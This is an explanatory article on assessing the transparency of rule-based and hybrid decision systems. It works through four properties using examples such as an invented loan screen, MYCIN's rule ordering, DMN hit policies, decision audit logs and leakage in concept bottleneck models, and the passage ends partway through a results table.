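# Judging the Transparency of Rule-Based and Hybrid Decision Systems: Named Components, Known Formulas, Observable Intermediates and Explicit Thresholds

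## The four properties and the systems they are used to judge

A decision system is anything that turns inputs about a case into an action or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, email providers to discard spam, and some courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. The term covers every step from input to action, including the preparation of the data, the rules, any statistical models, and the overrides that let staff change a result. Each step with its own inputs and output is a component.

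People write some components by hand, as rules or formulas. Nobody writes down the behaviour of a learned component; a training procedure fits it to data. Neural networks and language models belong here, and so does a regression whose weights came out of a dataset. A hybrid system has components of both kinds, and many hybrids are quite mundane. In a typical spam filter a learned model estimates the probability that a message is spam, and a hand-written rule discards the message if the probability exceeds some limit. The probability is an intermediate value, which means any quantity that the system computes between the raw input and the final decision. The limit is a threshold, a value at which a continuous quantity turns into a category or an action. The place where the model's output enters the rule is a handover point. (Handover points can also run the other way, from a hand-written formula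 into a learned component.)

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Claims that a person can follow such a system are common and often vague. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He split the term into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else a user can learn from the model after the fact, for instance from a sentence of justification, an image with its influential parts highlighted, or a list of similar past cases.

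An explanation can sound right without being faithful, that is, without describing the computation that produced the decision. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, and nothing in that training rewarded faithfulness. Its explanations could therefore sound right and still misdescribe how the first model chose. Lipton gives a similar example involving people: college admissions officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as leadership when the stated virtue masked discrimination.

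Post-hoc explanation is still useful because it works on models that nobody can read and doesn't reduce their accuracy. A doctor may also learn something from a set of similar cases, even if they reveal little about how the model works. Lipton also warned that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. But for judging transparency, a reason printed under a decision is only a claim about the system until someone shows that it accurately describes how the system reached that decision.

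### The four properties

Transparency is easier to judge one part at a time, so each of the four properties below covers a different question about a system.

| Property | What it requires | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Named components | Every component has a name that correctly describes what it does or measures. | What is this part? |
| Known formulas | For every component, a person can obtain the rule that turns its inputs into its output, constants included, and can compute with it. | How does this part get from its inputs to its output? |
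| Observable intermediates | For any single case, a person can read every value that the system computed along the way. | What happened at each step in this case? |
| Explicit thresholds | Every value at which a continuous quantity turns into a category or an action appears openly, as a number. | Where would the outcome have changed? |

No standards body or research paper appears to have proposed the four properties as a set, so there is no certification for systems that meet them. Each property has its own literature, though. For example, work on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then compute the decision from them, is relevant to named components. There is also a good deal of experimental work on whether people can compute with a formula once they have it.

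Other authors have proposed other fours, including a set of principles for automated scoring. The nearest relative comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They object that Lipton and other early writers offered neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing it, and they put forward four conditions to fill the gap:

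1. The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
2. The model keeps only the input information that the task needs.
3. The model's variables mean what the same words mean to the user, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for a person.
4. The model comes from a class that the user can reason about. A user who can only reason in linear terms needs a linear model.

The third condition is close to named components, and the fourth is close to known formulas with the user included. No condition is specifically about thresholds. A follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), presents the symmetries as properties that designers can test and build directly into a model's training or architecture.

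The first condition also shows why it helps to examine a model's parts. To confirm by trial alone that a user predicts a model correctly on every input, an examiner would have to test every input. A black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. The paper compares this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far larger, but 10^30 trials would still be impractical. Even a user who predicted every output might not know how the model produces them. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient.

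All four properties depend on the user, and a system can partly meet them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, similarly treats interpretability in general as relative to a user and as a spectrum, since a user may be able to match a model's reasoning on some inputs but not on others.

### Lipton's three notions

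The concepts behind the four properties go back largely to Lipton, who divided transparency into three notions. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node in a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

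Named components and known formulas together come close to decomposability. Explicit thresholds are a special case of decomposability worth treating separately, because a developer can describe a component quite well and still leave out a threshold value such as 150. Observable intermediates let a person who simulates the system by hand check each step. None of the four properties corresponds to algorithmic transparency, because they apply to the finished system and not to the procedure used to fit it.

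A system could have truthful names, published formulas, complete records and stated thresholds and still be far too large for anyone to think about at once, because none of the four properties limits size. Simulatability is stricter in this respect. A decision tree that applies twenty comparisons to each case can have over a million end points, so a person can follow any one case but can't survey the whole tree. Lipton allowed for this by suggesting two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

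A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion from a decomposable model by looking at one variable and its weight in isolation, even when the variable has a plain name and the weight is a known number. In a linear model, the weight on a variable can depend on which other variables are included. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

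The three notions remain in use, but their meanings have changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions, arranges them as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This is hard to reconcile with Lipton's account, in which designers often have to trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. The survey can nest the levels partly because it redefines algorithmic transparency to concern how a model gets from input to output, rather than how it is trained. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, also uses this new meaning.

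"Simulatability" has similarly come to have two meanings. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it to mean how well explanations help a person or another model predict a system's outputs. A person could score well on that measure without working through any calculation. The older sense is how far a person can work through the calculation by hand in reasonable time, and this is the useful one for a system of rules and formulas. Lipton advised fixing a definition before making any claim about interpretability, which is more necessary now that meanings have drifted for ten years.

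### Architectures that people can read from the start

In 2023, Kralisch, Zheltoukhov and colleagues produced a more ambitious list at AI Safety Camp, a team research programme. They were working on a framework of "inherently interpretable architectures", which aimed to design AI agents that people could understand from the start, in contrast to research that analyses an opaque network after training.

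Two of the proposed features, modularity and direct access, relate to the four properties. Modularity means that designers assign each function to a specific module, so an observer can trace an output back to the module that computed it and follow the intermediate outputs along the way. Direct access means that people should be able to read the structure in which the agent computes, such as a graph, without an intelligent translator. Translators raise the same concern as post-hoc explanations, because their account might differ from what the agent is computing.

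Modularity thus supports named components and observable intermediates, and direct access supports known formulas and observable intermediates. The match is loose because a module can do something other than its assigned function, so its name may be inaccurate, and because neither feature covers explicit thresholds. The proposers described the features as an aspiration. They thought some translation of the mathematics into readable form might be unavoidable, and that an agent computing in human language might lose flexibility or precision.

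### Why one judges properties and not types

A system's type does not determine how transparent it is, although a common view holds roughly that it does. Luke Muehlhauser described this view in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. On this view, logic-based systems are the most transparent, followed by decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables joined by probabilities). Neural networks are near the bottom, along with evolutionary algorithms, which produce candidate solutions by semi-random mutation and recombination.

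In a logic-based system, people usually write the knowledge as statements with precise meanings, and an engineer can sometimes prove that the system meets its specification. A neural network's behaviour is instead distributed across numerical weights that mean little to an observer.

Muehlhauser himself doubted that the ranking would hold up. He asked whether being logic-based reliably predicts a system's transparency, since logic and Bayesian networks can in principle express the same probabilistic model of the world. A logical system of 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he questioned whether the same would be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, since one can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a proposition. He also wondered how much of a system's apparent transparency comes from the user interface people use to inspect it.

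In a forum thread on these questions, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one reader answered that the query about X only works if the network has a node that corresponds exactly to X and somebody knows which node it is. The same reader proposed that transparency is the ability to write down valid proofs of how a system behaves. That would favour logic in practice, but it makes transparency a property that a system of any type might have or lack. Another reader distrusted readable source code because names influence what a reviewer expects the code to do. A function written to compute one thing may later compute two more, and occasionally fail on those, while its name still describes only the first. This reader suggested ignoring the source and testing the system from outside. A third reader replied with the example of quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. A thousand tests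 on large random lists would probably suggest that it is always fast, but an attacker who has seen the code can construct the rare list that makes it very slow.

John Wentworth took the point about names further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the same code could model how someone sleeps. Replacing the labels with random strings would leave the diagram's content unchanged but make it much harder to read. He thinks working out what a node stands for would then be the same problem as working out what a neuron stands for.

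A commenter agreed with the argument but thought the title too strong, because size also matters. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is usefully interpretable. This correction seems right, and it means that names and size explain much of what the ranking attributed to the type of method.

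Lipton had similarly argued that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues show that models of a single type can have different levels of transparency. A small set of readable rules is simulatable, but a larger set is merely decomposable, because a person has to break it into chunks. A set that is larger and more complicated still needs mathematical tools. They count a neural network with a single perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, as simulatable. Their classification gives multi-layer neural networks no level of transparency, so a model's type is still a fair first guess at its transparency. Billa et al. sort models by type, but they also capped the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable.

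The type of a hybrid system doesn't allow even a first guess at its transparency. A scoring formula that takes one of its inputs from a language model can be described as either rule-based or a neural network, and these types are at opposite ends of the 2013 ranking.

### A loan screen

A small invented loan screen has exactly this form. It computes three quantities for each applicant and combines them into a score.

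- Debt ratio: r = min(debt payments / income, 1). This is the share of income that goes to debt payments, with a cap at 1.
- History: h = min(months since last missed payment, 24) / 24. It rises from 0 just after a missed payment to 1 after two years.
- Employment stability: e, a number from 0 to 1. A language model reads a letter and returns this number.

The score is

S = 50(1 − r) + 30h + 20e

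and it runs from 0 to 100. A low debt ratio can contribute up to 50 points, a clean history up to 30 and stable employment up to 20. The screen then acts on the score as follows.

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| 60 or more | Approve |
| From 45 to below 60 | Refer to a person |
| Below 45 | Decline |

The language model is the only learned component. The system's one handover point is in the hand-written formula for S, where the model's output enters.

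## Listing every component before judging any of them

Nobody can judge a component that is missing from the list, and the missing ones are often dull. The documentation of a fraud detector will probably mention its neural network, but it may omit the script that fills in blank fields before the network runs. So the first job is to draw up an inventory, and verdicts should wait until it is complete. The procedure has five steps:

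1. Fix where the system begins and ends. It begins where raw input arrives from outside and ends with the action that affects somebody.
2. Trace one real case from raw input to action. Documentation describes what somebody intended to build, while a real case passes through whatever was running that day. A case with a blank field or an override will usually reveal more than a tidy one.
3. List each component with its inputs, output, author and version. Add any components that this particular case bypassed.
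4. Mark each component as hand-written, fitted in a readable form, or learned and opaque. A regression with eight readable weights is fitted in a readable form, while a language model is opaque.
5. Mark each handover point.

The list for the loan screen would begin as follows, with two further columns for author and version.

| Component | Inputs | Output | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Debt payments, income | r | Hand-written |
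| History | Months since last missed payment | h | Hand-written |
| Employment stability | Applicant's letter | e | Learned and opaque |
| Score | r, h and e | S | Hand-written, with a handover point where e enters |
| Action | S | Approve, refer or decline | Hand-written |

If the system ends with the answer that each applicant receives, the person who handles referrals belongs on the list as well.

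Filling in the inputs exposes two gaps. An applicant who has never missed a payment has no "months since last missed payment", and calculating the debt ratio for an applicant with no income means dividing by zero. A working version of the screen must do something in both cases, even if it only crashes, and that behavior is part of the decision system. A programmer may have chosen it without telling the people who set the lending policy.

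The inventory then becomes a table of components against the four properties. Each cell contains one of three marks and the evidence for it.

| Mark | When it applies | Example of evidence, for known formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The property holds for every case that the component handles | The formula from the running code, with all its constants |
| Partly met | The property holds for some cases or some of the component's contents | The history formula, with no value for people who have never missed a payment |
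| Not met | The property fails, or the examiner looked and found no evidence for it | A supplier's description of what the component is for |

Recording the evidence beside each mark lets a second examiner check it. A cell stays empty until somebody has examined the component for that criterion. If an examiner looks for thresholds in a component and finds none, the component counts as met for explicit thresholds. If a developer refuses access, the mark is "not met", because otherwise the components kept most secret would never be judged.

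### What the rules of MYCIN left out

A printout of the rules may not cover every component, even when a system contains no learning. MYCIN, an expert system (a program that represents a human expert's knowledge), used if-then rules to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. William Clancey tried to reuse its rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. As Clancey explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, GUIDON could show students the rules but couldn't fully explain MYCIN's approach to a problem. Part of that approach lay in the order of the conditions inside each rule.

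To reach a conclusion, MYCIN collected all the rules that bore on it and checked their conditions in order. It treated each unsettled condition as a new question, which it answered with further rules or by asking the user. One rule had five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

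If all five of the rule's conditions held, MYCIN recorded evidence for two bacteria, with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2. The order of the conditions makes no difference in pure logic, but it meant that MYCIN established meningitis before asking what type it was. MYCIN also checked age before alcoholism, so it never asked whether a child was an alcoholic. The age condition depends on the social assumption that people who are not adults are not alcoholics, which the rule does not state.

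Clancey recovered the larger plan by arranging all the rules as a tree under the top rule and noting when the program settled each goal. MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection, then which broad kind, then whether any cultures were contaminated, and so on down to specific bacteria. Clancey thought this sensible strategy of working from the general to the particular could be useful to a student, but no rule contained it.

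MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In the original report, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey called this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". It still had visible effects, such as whether MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroid use. Someone watching a consultation therefore couldn't tell which parts of the sequence of questions reflected medical judgement and which reflected only the order in which rules were entered.

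MYCIN also had defaults that looked like ordinary medical rules. One of them gave equal support to two possible answers if it was unknown whether an organism could grow in oxygen and the culture was more than two days old. MYCIN ran such rules only after all the ordinary rules about the same quantity. Had it run this one first, the quantity would still have been unknown, and the default could have applied to organisms that the ordinary rules were about to classify. Similarly, if the result of a gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups) was unknown and the organism was a coccus, MYCIN assumed that it was gram-positive. To know what either rule does, a reader needs to know when the program runs it. The interpreter determines this, not the rule, so the interpreter needs its own row in the component table.

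When Clancey's team rebuilt the rules in a new system called NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out why each condition was there. This is a practical reason to record each rule's authors while they can still be found.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still regarded the order of conditions as crucial to MYCIN's correct operation, though he had become less sure about the contrast between implicit and explicit knowledge. MYCIN didn't understand alcoholism, so a separate rule about age and alcoholism would perhaps not make the meaning any more explicit to the program. But a person drawing up an inventory can find, date and dispute a separate rule much more easily than a position in a sequence. Clancey also noted that spelling out when a rule applies means the program needs more information about each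 case, and may then fail to use the rule where it would have helped.

### Stating how conflicts are resolved

Rules can conflict when one case satisfies several of them, so the system needs a way to choose. *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), a standard from the Object Management Group, requires each decision table to declare its method. Each row is typically a rule, with conditions on the left and an output on the right. A letter in the corner indicates one of seven "hit policies", which determine what happens when several rules match.

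Their effects are easiest to see in an invented table with two rules. Rule 1 gives business customers a 10% discount, and rule 2 gives a 15% discount on orders of ten or more items. A business customer who orders twelve items satisfies both.

| Hit policy | Treatment of several matching rules | Discount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | Rules may not overlap | None, because the table is invalid |
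| Any | Rules may overlap if their outputs agree | Undefined, because 10% and 15% differ |
| Priority | Return the output that ranks highest in a separate list | 15%, if the list puts 15% first |
| First | Return the output of the first matching rule | 10% |
| Output order | Return all outputs, in ranked order | 15%, 10% |
| Rule order | Return all outputs, in the order of the rules | 10%, 15% |
| Collect | Return all outputs in any order, or their sum, minimum, maximum or count | 25%, if the table adds them |

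The same two rules can thus give a discount of 10%, 15% or 25%, or no valid answer. A component list with both rules but not the letter would not be enough to determine the result.

The standard deals with several of the problems that Clancey found. The order of conditions within a rule doesn't affect the result, so nobody can hide a strategy there. The order of rules matters only under the First and Rule order policies, which require numbered rules. OMG advises care with both and doesn't consider First tables good practice, because they give no clear overview of the logic and are hard to validate by hand. Defaults are visible too, because the table's author can underline the output to use when no rule matches, as with a private customer who orders five items and matches neither rule.

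Software products differ, however, in what they do when the author declares no hit policy. The engine described in Camunda's *DMN Hit Policy* treats such a table as Unique. In the tool covered by Red Hat's *Hit policies for guided decision tables*, the default is None, which lets several rows run while the tool warns about conflicts. A table copied from one product to the other could therefore behave differently even if its rows stay the same. Red Hat also offers Resolved Hit, which lets an author give the third row priority over the first without moving either row. This is convenient for an alphabetical table, but it will mislead anyone who reads from the top and stops at the first match. The version column should therefore cover both the rules and the software that runs them.

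A hit policy determines which rule prevails but doesn't record why. OMG's tables can include an annotation column, which doesn't affect the output and is a natural place for the reason.

### Overrides

Manual overrides lie outside any rule table and can defeat every rule in it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (draft, 1995) describes a much-patched system for radiation treatment that gave at least one cancer patient a fatal dose because the operator had overridden the emergency stop, which had repeatedly raised false alarms. An inventory of that system's rules would have listed the emergency stop, but to be useful it would also have had to show who could override the stop and how often they did.

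### How a team checked 327 rules on paper

Once the list is complete, an examiner can check whether the hand-written rules fit together. The agency's team checked PAMEX this way, an expert system with 327 rules and 20 input variables that recommends maintenance for asphalt-type roads. They worked with pen and paper, using a computer for tasks such as matrix calculations, and found programming errors that neither the developers nor the users had known about.

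The team followed the handbook's procedures, which begin by dividing the rules into parts. PAMEX has two main parts. The first computes measures of a road's condition, such as the Pavement Serviceability Index, and the second is a set of rules that uses these measures to choose the maintenance work.

If no expert is available to suggest a division, the analyst can find one with a matrix that has a row and a column for every variable. The analyst writes a 1 wherever the row's variable appears in the conditions of a rule that sets the column's variable, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by itself shows which variables influence others through one intermediate value, and multiplying again shows longer chains. Variables that depend on mostly the same inputs probably belong together.

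The next step is to prove two things about each part. The handbook demonstrates them on a toy investment adviser with six rules, two of which decide whether a person has discretionary income:

- If the person owns a boat or a luxury car, discretionary income exists.
- If the person owns neither, it does not.

Write A for "owns a boat" and B for "owns a luxury car". The rules are complete if every possible case reaches some conclusion, which means that at least one rule's conditions always hold:

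(A or B) or (not A and not B) = always true

They are consistent if no case reaches two incompatible conclusions, which means that the conditions of both rules never hold together:

(A or B) and (not A and not B) = never true

The analyst then joins the parts one at a time and shows that the larger system keeps both properties. The logic is mechanical, but deciding which conclusions are incompatible takes knowledge of the subject. For example, recommending both stocks and a bank account is a contradiction only if the adviser is supposed to recommend a single investment.

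Proof that a set of rules is complete shows that it needs no default for unmatched cases, and proof that it is consistent shows that it needs no hit policy to choose between incompatible conclusions.

Dividing a system into parts makes the work manageable. The handbook groups inputs into regions where every condition in the rules has the same truth value, since two cases from one region must get the same result. The toy adviser has four yes-or-no inputs, so it has 16 regions. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs could have 2^20 regions, or just over a million. If it splits into two separate parts with ten inputs each, the total falls to 2 × 2^10 = 2,048, plus a few for the rules that combine the results. PAMEX's inputs needn't all be yes-or-no questions, but dividing the system reduces the number of regions in the same way.

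The PAMEX result comes from the handbook's foreword, which gives no count or examples of the errors. The team was also testing its own method on a single system. This is weak evidence that the method works well in general. It is better evidence that people can write and use hundreds of readable rules without noticing that some are wrong.

A proof can show that the rules are complete and consistent, but not that they are correct. The two rules about discretionary income meet both conditions, but as the handbook observes, owning a boat or a luxury car doesn't mean that a person has money to spare.

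### What to record at a handover point

The method of regions assumes that the rules don't call outside numerical software, so it can't be applied directly to a hybrid system. Nobody has written down the conditions under which a neural network returns 0.72 rather than 0.76, so at a handover point an examiner relies more on records of individual cases.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes what those records should contain. He gives the example of a payment system in which a learned model scores each transaction for risk and a rule sends those above a threshold for review. One transaction scores 0.72, the threshold is 0.75, and the payment goes through. It later turns out to be fraudulent. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs four things:

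- the score that the model returned
- the threshold in force at the time
- the path through the rules, meaning which rules the system evaluated and what each one returned
- the context behind the threshold, such as the type of transaction it was meant for

A reviewer could not tell from a log that held only "0.72, approved" whether the model had underestimated the risk or the threshold was too high for this type of transaction. Solozobov points out that many logs let someone replay a decision but not judge whether the process was appropriate. For the learned component, he would also keep the model version, the version of the code that prepares its inputs, and any transformations before or after the model runs.

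The model and the rules on either side of a handover point often write to separate logs, with different formats and retention periods. Data scientists may be responsible for the model while a business or compliance team controls the rules, and neither may fully understand how the two interact. The entry for a handover point should therefore name an owner on each side, and both logs should use the same case number so that someone can match their records.

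A full record can still describe a bad decision. In another of Solozobov's examples, a transaction that should have scored 0.85 scores only 0.62 because the model received outdated information. That score is below the review threshold, so the transaction passes, and its record looks like that of a harmless one. The record accurately shows what the system received, but only a comparison with the original data, or news of the fraud itself, would expose the mistake. Similarly, records of human overrides can show that a reviewer stepped in, but not whether the reviewer thought about the case or merely clicked a button.

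Solozobov's framework is a proposal built on four of his own earlier papers. He supports it by argument and did not test it on working systems. He used it to rate four types of system on whether they produce six kinds of evidence without extra instrumentation. In his judgement, rule engines produce five of the six, hybrids three, learned models with human oversight one, and systems of several cooperating AI agents none. The high rating for rule engines depends on his view that the rules and the inputs are enough to reconstruct a decision. They would not have been enough for MYCIN, which also required the order in which its interpreter ran the rules.

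## Named components: testing whether each part is what its name says

The name of each component in an inventory usually comes from its builder, who had hopes for what it would do. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked AI researchers, himself included, for labelling parts of their programs with words such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and misleads himself most. McDermott's test was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding.

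Modest words can mislead in the same way. In a later commentary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott spent three pages on "is a". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people. An assessor who cites a benchmark as evidence for a component's name therefore has to check whether the benchmark's own name is accurate too.

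The G0034 test replaces a component's name with a meaningless label, which takes only a text editor, and checks whether a reader can still work out the name. In the loan screen, "debt ratio" passes because the formula divides debt payments by income. "Employment stability" fails because the reader sees only a language model that reads a letter and returns a number from 0 to 1. The model's prompt presumably asks for employment stability, but that shows only what someone wanted the model to measure, so the prompt is a wishful mnemonic too.

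### Three criteria for a correct name

A component that only calculates, such as the score S, needs a name that describes the calculation. A name that claims to measure something has to meet three criteria:

1. It refers to something outside the system, which a person could in principle go and check.
2. Its definition lets two people who look at the same case assign the same value.
3. The value varies with that thing and with nothing else.

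Hand-written components can fail these tests too. The loan screen's "history" is the time since the last missed payment. An applicant who missed ten payments in a row and then none for two years gets h = 1, the same as an applicant who missed a single payment two years ago. Two people would agree on the value, but "history" suggests a broader measure than the formula computes. Renaming the component "time since last missed payment" fixes the problem.

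For learned components the third criterion causes most of the trouble, because nobody chose what the value should depend on.

### A correct name as a translation

Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, offer a way to state precisely what a correct name does. They treat it as a translation from a variable in the machine to a variable in a person's own understanding. The translation works if two routes lead to the same place:

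translate, then reason = reason, then translate

Inference equivariance is the paper's term for two procedures giving the same result. In the first, a person translates the machine's values into familiar terms and draws a conclusion from them. In the second, the machine draws the conclusion and the person translates it.

The example in the paper is Donald Duck, who is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat. It has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. The wheel is at 1 and the display shows 3. He turns the wheel to 6, and later finds himself sweating while the display shows 1. At position 4 the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He can now reach the same conclusion in two ways:

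- Thermostat: wheel at 4 → display shows 2 → comfortable
- Donald: wheel at 4 → medium heat → comfortable

Donald got this right because he worked out that a lower number means a warmer room. If a label over the display had read "temperature", it would have misled him. He would have taken the fall from 3 to 1 to mean that the room was getting colder, while the thermostat was making it hotter.

A translation can also be correct in only some regions. Donald has tried only a few positions of the wheel, so his reading of the display may be wrong at the others. In the component table, a name that is correct only in some cases would count as partly met.

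Checking all this directly is hard for the same reason as testing a user's predictions on every possible input. With n yes-or-no variables, a complete check has to compare the two routes in 2^n states, which is over a billion when n is 30.

Barbiero and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the work, including checking each step separately. They argue that a person can understand a step from the variables directly connected to it, without retracing the earlier steps, much as someone can use a thermostat without knowing any electronics. This saves work in the same way as dividing a large set of rules into parts. Ten steps with three yes-or-no inputs each need only 10 × 2^3 = 80 comparisons.

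Another approach is to redesign the system so that a person deals with only a few variables at a time. Most users would be unable to work a thermostat with 100 knobs if an unknown few of them mattered on any given day. A thermostat with 365 knobs would be easy to use if only one worked each day and a light showed which.

The paper combines these ideas in a design called "neural generation, interpretable execution". A neural network produces the named concepts and the weights of a simple model, which then computes the decision. In a driving example, the network detects an ambulance but no green light. It gives the ambulance concept a weight of 2 and the green light concept a weight of −3. The weighted sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−3) = 2, so the car brakes.

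The proposal is theoretical. Its last step, a sum, is much easier to check than its first, in which a network generates concepts such as "ambulance". The paper acknowledges that the first step needs its own procedure for verifying that "ambulance" means an ambulance. Research on concept bottleneck models has studied this problem in the most detail.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

A standard test case is a dataset of bird photographs in which people have marked 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wings, and the task is to identify one of 200 species. A concept bottleneck model handles a photograph in three steps:

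1. A neural network called the concept encoder turns the photograph into one number per concept, for example 0.93 for "black wings".
2. A second component, the label predictor, computes the species from those numbers.
3. A person can read the numbers, overwrite any that look wrong, and have the label predictor compute the species again. Researchers call this an intervention.

If the concepts match their names, the person can trace each answer to facts about the bird. How closely they match depends partly on how the model is trained. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model, which go back to Koh and colleagues (2020).

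| Training | Concept encoder learns from | Label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | People's concept labels | People's concept labels and the correct answers |
| Sequential | People's concept labels | The finished encoder's outputs and the correct answers |
| Joint | People's concept labels and the correct answers | The encoder's outputs and the correct answers, at the same time |

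Joint training minimises a weighted total of two errors:

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the final answer)

The developer chooses λ. A high value makes the encoder follow the human labels closely. At λ = 0 the labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary neural network with concept names attached to some of its values.

The form of the numbers also matters. Hard concepts are either 0 or 1, soft concepts are probabilities such as 0.93, and some models use logits, unbounded numbers that a formula can convert into probabilities.

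### Leakage: a value that carries more than its name

Soft values leave room for information that has nothing to do with the concept. Take an invented model that distinguishes two species of bird, A and B, and has a concept called "striped wings". Half the birds of each species have stripes, so stripes alone are useless for telling the species apart. After joint training, the encoder returns these values:

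| Bird | Value of "striped wings" |
|---|---|
| Species A, striped | 0.9 |
| Species B, striped | 0.8 |
| Species A, plain | 0.2 |
| Species B, plain | 0.1 |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is right every time. But the value also identifies the species exactly, and a flexible enough label predictor will use this extra information, which is called leakage. The model's explanation, "striped wings, therefore species A", would then give the wrong reason for the prediction, even though the wings are striped and the species is A.

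*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that the person in the picture is male. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can therefore push information about spread into the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information, and the recommendation could shift for no clinical reason.

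Training encourages this because it rewards a value for containing information about the concept and doesn't penalise it for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it keeps only that information. Concept accuracy is evidence of sufficiency, but the third criterion for a correct name also requires minimality.

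### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compare what the model's value for a concept reveals about the final answer with what the true value reveals. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(model's value, answer) − I(true value, answer)] / H(answer))

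where I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the bird example, the two species are equally common, so H is 1 bit. True stripes reveal 0 bits about the species and the model's value reveals the whole bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum, for a concept with perfect accuracy.

A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how well two concepts predict each other in the model with how well they do in reality. If "striped wings" predicts "long beak" better in the model's values than it does among actual birds, one of those values contains information about the other concept that its name doesn't account for.

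Their experiments show that accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. They matched pairs of models that had nearly the same scores on concepts and on the task, then replaced each model's predicted concept values with the true ones. The last column below gives the resulting loss of accuracy, relative to a label predictor trained on true values from the start.

| Synthetic dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Loss with true values |
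|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

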